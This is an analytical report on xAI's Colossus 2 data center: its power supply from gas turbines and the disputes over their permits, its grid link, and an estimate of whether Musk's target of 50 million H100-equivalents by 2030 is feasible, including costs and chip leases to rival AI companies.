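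The November and December batches appear to be for two more sites in Southaven, called Gun Range and Spam, which together are to hold about 420,000 GB300s. Musk expected Gun Range to start by the end of November and Spam in December. Gun Range is a former training ground for police and firefighters, where xAI is constructing two buildings for training AI models. Spam is a warehouse that used to store the canned meat, which xAI is converting to run finished models.

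Networking, as well as electricity, could delay them. iXBT (2026), another Russian technology site, reported in September that xAI adds GPUs at Colossus 2 in steps of 110,000 and that the main limits are optical links and network equipment. If so, networking is slowing the deployment of GPUs, as it probably did at Colossus 1 in September 2024.

### Power from across the state line

Colossus 2 ran for its first year without power from the public grid. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was studying connections of between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, but xAI had not made a final request. The company instead bought a former Duke Energy power plant site in Southaven, just over the Mississippi border, and filled it with gas turbines on trailers. Power lines carry the electricity to the data center. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster.

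Mississippi's environmental regulator treated the turbines as mobile equipment that needed no permit for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that federal law counts them as stationary, since a turbine on a trailer can't drive itself anywhere. While the two sides disagreed, the fleet kept growing:

| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | not known |
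| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW |
| April 2026 | 46 | not known |
| Mid-May 2026 | about 59 | about 1.3 GW |

In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for a separate, permanent plant with 41 turbines and about 1.2 GW of capacity. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit in April. None of the 41 turbines was in place by mid-May, so the plant had not yet added any power.

The NAACP sued in April, represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. It accused xAI of running a "personal power plant" without permits, and said that the turbines released nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde, which harm health. The plaintiffs had been watching the site closely and thought there were 33 turbines, but the regulator then confirmed 46.

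In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. xAI was arguing to keep the turbines on, but its statement is also good evidence of how completely Colossus 2 depended on them. In the fall, a court rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to block the lawsuit. xAI also failed to get the case dismissed, ServerNews reported in November.

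By then xAI had already agreed to remove its 69 temporary turbines. In August 2026 ServerNews reported that an agreed order between the company and the Mississippi regulator set a timetable for removing them over the following year, starting that month. Neighbors may notice little difference, because the permanent plant that replaces the turbines also burns gas. The regulator also sought about $6.1 million in penalties over three sites where it alleged xAI had begun earthworks before a stormwater permit covered them. xAI said it was cooperating.

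The grid connection came last. On November 29, 2026, Musk announced a 500-kilovolt link to the federal power company TVA, which he said would supply almost a gigawatt more. TVA publicly welcomed SpaceX as a customer. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) describes the campus as already drawing power, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) describes the connection as still in progress and notes that TVA had confirmed neither the amount nor a date. TVA's last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. The gigawatt figure therefore comes only from Musk, and Colossus 2 may be able to draw less than that from the grid today.

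The turbines saved xAI about thirteen months, the time between the first cluster's start in October 2025 and the grid announcement. They also determined how fast the site grew afterward. Generating capacity was about 0.5 GW when Musk claimed a gigawatt of computing, and it reached 1.3 GW in May 2026, a month before Epoch AI's estimate of the site came close to a gigawatt. The lawsuit and permit disputes do not seem to have delayed any chips, since xAI kept adding turbines throughout.

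A lack of power could still delay xAI in reaching the year-end target. Musk's forecast implies 1.21 million GPUs at Colossus 2, which would need about 2.6 GW for the computers alone and perhaps 3.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. 69 temporary turbines would provide about 1.5 GW if they were the average size of the units Cleanview counted in May. Even if all of them were still running and TVA supplied a full gigawatt, xAI would have about 2.5 GW.

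## Is 50 million H100-equivalents by 2030 within reach?

The odds that xAI will reach 50 million H100-equivalents by Musk's deadline of July 22, 2030 look about even. They depend mainly on how quickly computing power gets cheaper and on whether other AI companies keep paying xAI high rents. By late 2026 xAI was ahead of the growth path that leads to the target, but it still needed to grow its computing power about 29-fold in less than four years. The grid and turbine capacity around Memphis may be too small even for Musk's 2026 targets, which are far lower. A related claim, that xAI will have more computing power than everyone else combined, will almost certainly turn out false.

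### What Musk said

In a July 2025 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs*, Musk set a goal of "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute (but much better power-efficiency)". Because the goal is an amount of computing power, xAI could reach it with about 20 million Blackwell GPUs, or with fewer of any faster successor.

In August 2025 Musk wrote that, after more thought, he still considered the 50 million figure about right. He added, "Eventually, billions", according to the financial site Barchart, but gave no date for that.

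Musk made a bolder claim in a December 24, 2025 post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else*: "xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else combined in <5 years". The deadline for this claim is December 2030, and whether it comes true depends as much on xAI's rivals as on xAI.

### The growth rate

xAI started from 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025, so the goal requires this growth:

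50,000,000 ÷ 276,000 ≈ 181-fold in five years ≈ 2.8-fold per year

That is a doubling every eight months. The table compares this path with Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites.

| Date | Path to 50 million | Estimate for both sites |
|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2025 | 0.28 million | 0.28 million |
| June 15, 2026 | 0.70 million | 1.39 million |
| November 30, 2026 | 1.13 million | 1.75 million |
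| End of 2027 | 3.5 million | |
| End of 2028 | 9.9 million | |
| July 22, 2029 | 17.7 million | |
| July 22, 2030 | 50 million | |

In mid-June 2026, xAI had twice as much computing power as the path to 50 million H100-equivalents by 2030 required, and doubling it every 9.5 months would have been enough to reach the target. By the end of November, xAI had about 1.5 times the required amount and needed to double its computing power every nine months, because its estimated total had grown by 26% while the required amount had grown by 61%.

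An early lead is weak evidence that xAI will reach 50 million, because the required growth is exponential. With a doubling every eight months, having twice the required compute puts xAI only eight months ahead of schedule, and a single late building or substation could erase that lead. Half of the 50 million would arrive in the last eight months before the deadline, and three quarters in the last sixteen.

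Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single AI data center has grown 3.3-fold per year since August 2024. If xAI's total grew that fast from July 2025, it would reach 108 million H100-equivalents by the deadline. But the trend is based on only ten data points. When Epoch AI simulated the errors in them, growth rates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold per year. At 2.3-fold, xAI would reach only 18 million.

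Different companies hold the record for the largest AI data center at different times, so the record can grow faster than any one company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest site it projects for early 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. xAI's goal of 50 million is more than 13 times that.

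### Power and cost

Colossus 2 gives a good idea of what 50 million H100-equivalents would take with 2026 technology. Epoch AI puts its capital cost in June 2026 at $35.8 billion, for 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power. Each H100-equivalent therefore needs about 0.85 kilowatts and costs about $32,000:

50 million × 0.85 kW ≈ 42.5 GW of IT power

50 million × $32,000 ≈ $1.6 trillion

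That is about 27 times the IT power of both Colossus sites in November 2026. Cooling and other overhead would bring the total to around 60 GW. Barchart estimated a similar cost, $1–2 trillion, from the price of H100s alone.

Better chips would lower both numbers a lot. Tom's Hardware estimated in July 2025 that the goal would take 14.6 GW with B300s (the GPUs in GB300 systems), 9.4 GW with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and 4.7 GW with Feynman, the one after that. It called the later figures speculative. All three are too low to compare with Epoch AI's because they cover only the GPUs, not servers and networking. Tom's Hardware also counted a B300 as 4.8 H100s, based on its 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI's 8-bit comparison gives about 2.5.

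The ratios between generations are more useful. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Rubin needs about a third less power than the B300 for the same work, and Feynman needs half as much as Rubin. Rubin may do better than that, because the same article lists it as 3.3 times as fast as the B300 on 4-bit numbers for 1.3 times the power. The lower figures below assume an equal gain in 8-bit speed. The cost figures assume that a gigawatt of data center will still cost $38 billion, Epoch AI's estimate, which may be optimistic if newer chips cost more per watt.

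| If all 50 million ran on | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 42.5 GW | $1.6 trillion |
| Rubin | 16–27 GW | $0.6–1.0 trillion |
| Feynman | 8–14 GW | $0.3–0.5 trillion |

The real fleet would be a mix. But since most of the capacity would arrive in 2029 and 2030, the newest chips would dominate.

### What xAI is spending

SpaceX spent $16.4 billion of capital on AI in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). It expects total capital spending of $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter. If AI's share stays the same, about $29–34 billion of that would go to AI.

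At that pace, xAI would spend roughly $450–510 billion between October 2026 and the deadline, enough to buy about 15 million H100-equivalents at 2026 prices. To reach 50 million without spending faster, xAI would need the average cost per H100-equivalent to fall from $32,000 to about $10,000, which is at the upper end of the Feynman estimate. Spending may well rise further. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, cites analysts who expect SpaceX's total capital spending to grow from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

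Musk forecasts much faster growth than the 50 million goal requires. On the August 2026 earnings call, he said he expected more than 2 GW of computing by the end of 2026 and closer to 10 GW than 5 GW a year later (SpaceX transcript, 2026). In October he said he would be surprised by less than 13 GW at the end of 2027, according to the investor newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

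Even with Blackwell chips, 13 GW would be about 15 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what the path to 50 million requires by then. Musk's forecast implies adding an average of about 2.5 GW per quarter in 2027, but SpaceX added only 0.3 GW in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost in 2027 at $225 billion or more, which is above the analysts' forecast for 2028. The chips would be worth 29–58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue, while Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16%. Musk's forecast will probably prove much too high, but about 3 GW at the end of 2027 would be enough to stay on the path.

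On the October call, SpaceX also spoke of bringing "roughly 200,000 GB300s online per month". If xAI kept that up until July 2030 and its chips were on average twice as fast as a GB300, it would have about 48 million H100-equivalents, so the goal doesn't require an implausible number of chips. However, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Colossus 2 gained only about 140,000 GPUs between mid-June and the end of November, or roughly 25,000 a month.

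### Power plants, memory and satellites

Musk wants far more power and cooling than his GPUs need, so that the GPUs, which are more expensive, don't sit idle. In August he set a tentative target of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but expected to get about 15 GW because perhaps a quarter of the projects would run late. xAI had ordered a complete power plant from overseas in 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX now casts its own turbine blades. The turbines and grid connection at Colossus 2 add up to about 2.5 GW at most, so most of the 15 GW would have to be new.

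Musk named memory chips as the current bottleneck. He said output was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. SpaceX has decided to build only on Nvidia systems, and Musk said he expected to receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. That would help xAI get GPUs before its rivals, but it also makes the goal depend on one supplier's output.

Some of the computing power could come from orbit. SpaceX plans to start launching AI satellites called Starmind in 2027, each essentially a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. By the estimates above, one satellite would provide about 360–610 H100-equivalents. SpaceX had roughly 10,200 Starlink communications satellites in orbit in mid-2026. The same number of Starminds would provide about 4–6 million H100-equivalents, or around a tenth of the goal.

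Launching that many by 2030 would be hard to justify on cost. In space, a computer can lose heat only by radiating it away. Sacra's *CoreWeave of space* estimates that each rack needs about 250 square meters of radiators, and that orbital data centers become cheaper than those on the ground only if launch costs fall below $200 per kilogram. Reaching that price depends on SpaceX's new rocket, Starship. Satellites are therefore unlikely to decide whether xAI reaches 50 million.

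### Renting chips to rivals

xAI has become a landlord for other AI companies, including direct competitors of Grok. Bavto (2026) gives the terms of the two largest leases. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, about $45 billion in total, and has all of Colossus 1. Epoch AI also lists it as a user of Colossus 2. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in total, for around 110,000 GPUs. In the summer of 2026 SpaceX signed a further $6.7 billion of contracts, which run for six months from October.

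Together these leases bring in about $3.3 billion a month, or $10 billion a quarter. That is roughly a third of what SpaceX seems set to spend on AI in the fourth quarter, before the cost of running the data centers.

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that new spending on computing pays for itself in less than a year. The Google lease makes this plausible. A cluster of 110,000 Blackwell GPUs costs a little over $9 billion by Epoch AI's figures, and Google's rent would cover that in about ten months, not counting electricity and other running costs. Morningstar reported a payback of under a month for the Anthropic contract, but it used a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from a draft of SpaceX's filing. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $38 million per megawatt, so the draft's figure presumably leaves out the chips.

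With a one-year payback, xAI could double its capacity every year without borrowing if it rented out everything it built, reinvested all the rent and had no running costs. To reach the goal, it needs to grow capacity about 2.5-fold per year from November 2026. Cheaper chips and debt could cover much of the difference, but in practice xAI has to pay running costs and keep some chips for Grok.

Musk didn't specify in his post whether chips that xAI rents out count toward the 50 million. They fit the post's plain wording because they are online and xAI owns them, so the estimates in this section include them. But in a separate post that day, he described the existing GPUs as "operational for training Grok", and readers could reasonably have expected the 50 million to serve xAI's own models. In August 2026, he said that perhaps 10% of the company's computing power would go to training Grok, which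 would be 5 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents.

In November 2026, xAI had at most 1.2 million H100-equivalents for its own use, excluding Colossus 1 and Google's share and assuming Google rents Blackwell chips. That is barely above the path to 50 million by 2030, and subtracting Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 could put xAI below it.

### More than everyone else combined

Epoch AI estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents in operation in March 2026. The estimate assumes that all chips sold through 2025 were running by then. xAI had 0.83 million in early April, or about 4% of that total.

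Even if xAI has 50 million H100-equivalents by December 2030, it will have more than everyone else combined only if their total stays below that number. They already had more than 19 million in March 2026, so they could grow by only about 22% a year. They plan to grow much faster. Seven of the non-xAI sites that Epoch AI tracks, including Hyperion, are due to reach a combined 16 million by April 2028, and Epoch AI's data cover only about a quarter of the world's capacity.

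If everyone else only doubled their stock each year, they would have over 500 million H100-equivalents by 2030, ten times Musk's goal for xAI. Tom's Hardware thought xAI could become the largest AI company but was unlikely to outdo Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the rest combined. That seems right, and if anything too generous to the claim that xAI will outdo them all.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

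The path to 50 million is not very demanding in 2027. The third building at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects in late February, would bring the two sites' total to about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, a level the path doesn't reach until July. If xAI also installs the rest of the GPUs that Musk promised for 2026, it will have about 3.3 million, enough to stay on the path until mid-December 2027 even if those chips arrive a year late.

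The first hard test comes in 2028, when xAI has to triple its computing power to 9.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. That would take between 5 and 8.5 GW of IT power, depending on the chips. If xAI has fewer than 5 million by then, its computing power would have to grow more than fourfold per year to reach the target, faster than that of the largest single site has grown.

The cost of the first large Rubin clusters will give an earlier indication of whether the target is within reach. If they cost more than $20,000 per H100-equivalent, xAI would need either a much cheaper successor or about twice the spending it planned for late 2026. SpaceX also hopes to get chips in volume from its planned factory, Terafab, around the third quarter of 2028, which would make xAI less dependent on Nvidia.

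The rental business is the most fragile part of the plan. One customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI division still lost $1.26 billion that quarter, about half its first-quarter loss. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the expansion needs customers outside the technology industry. The Anthropic lease ends in May 2029 and the Google lease the following month, just as xAI would have to pay for most of its 50 million H100-equivalents. Whether the two companies will renew, and at what price, should become clearer in late 2028.
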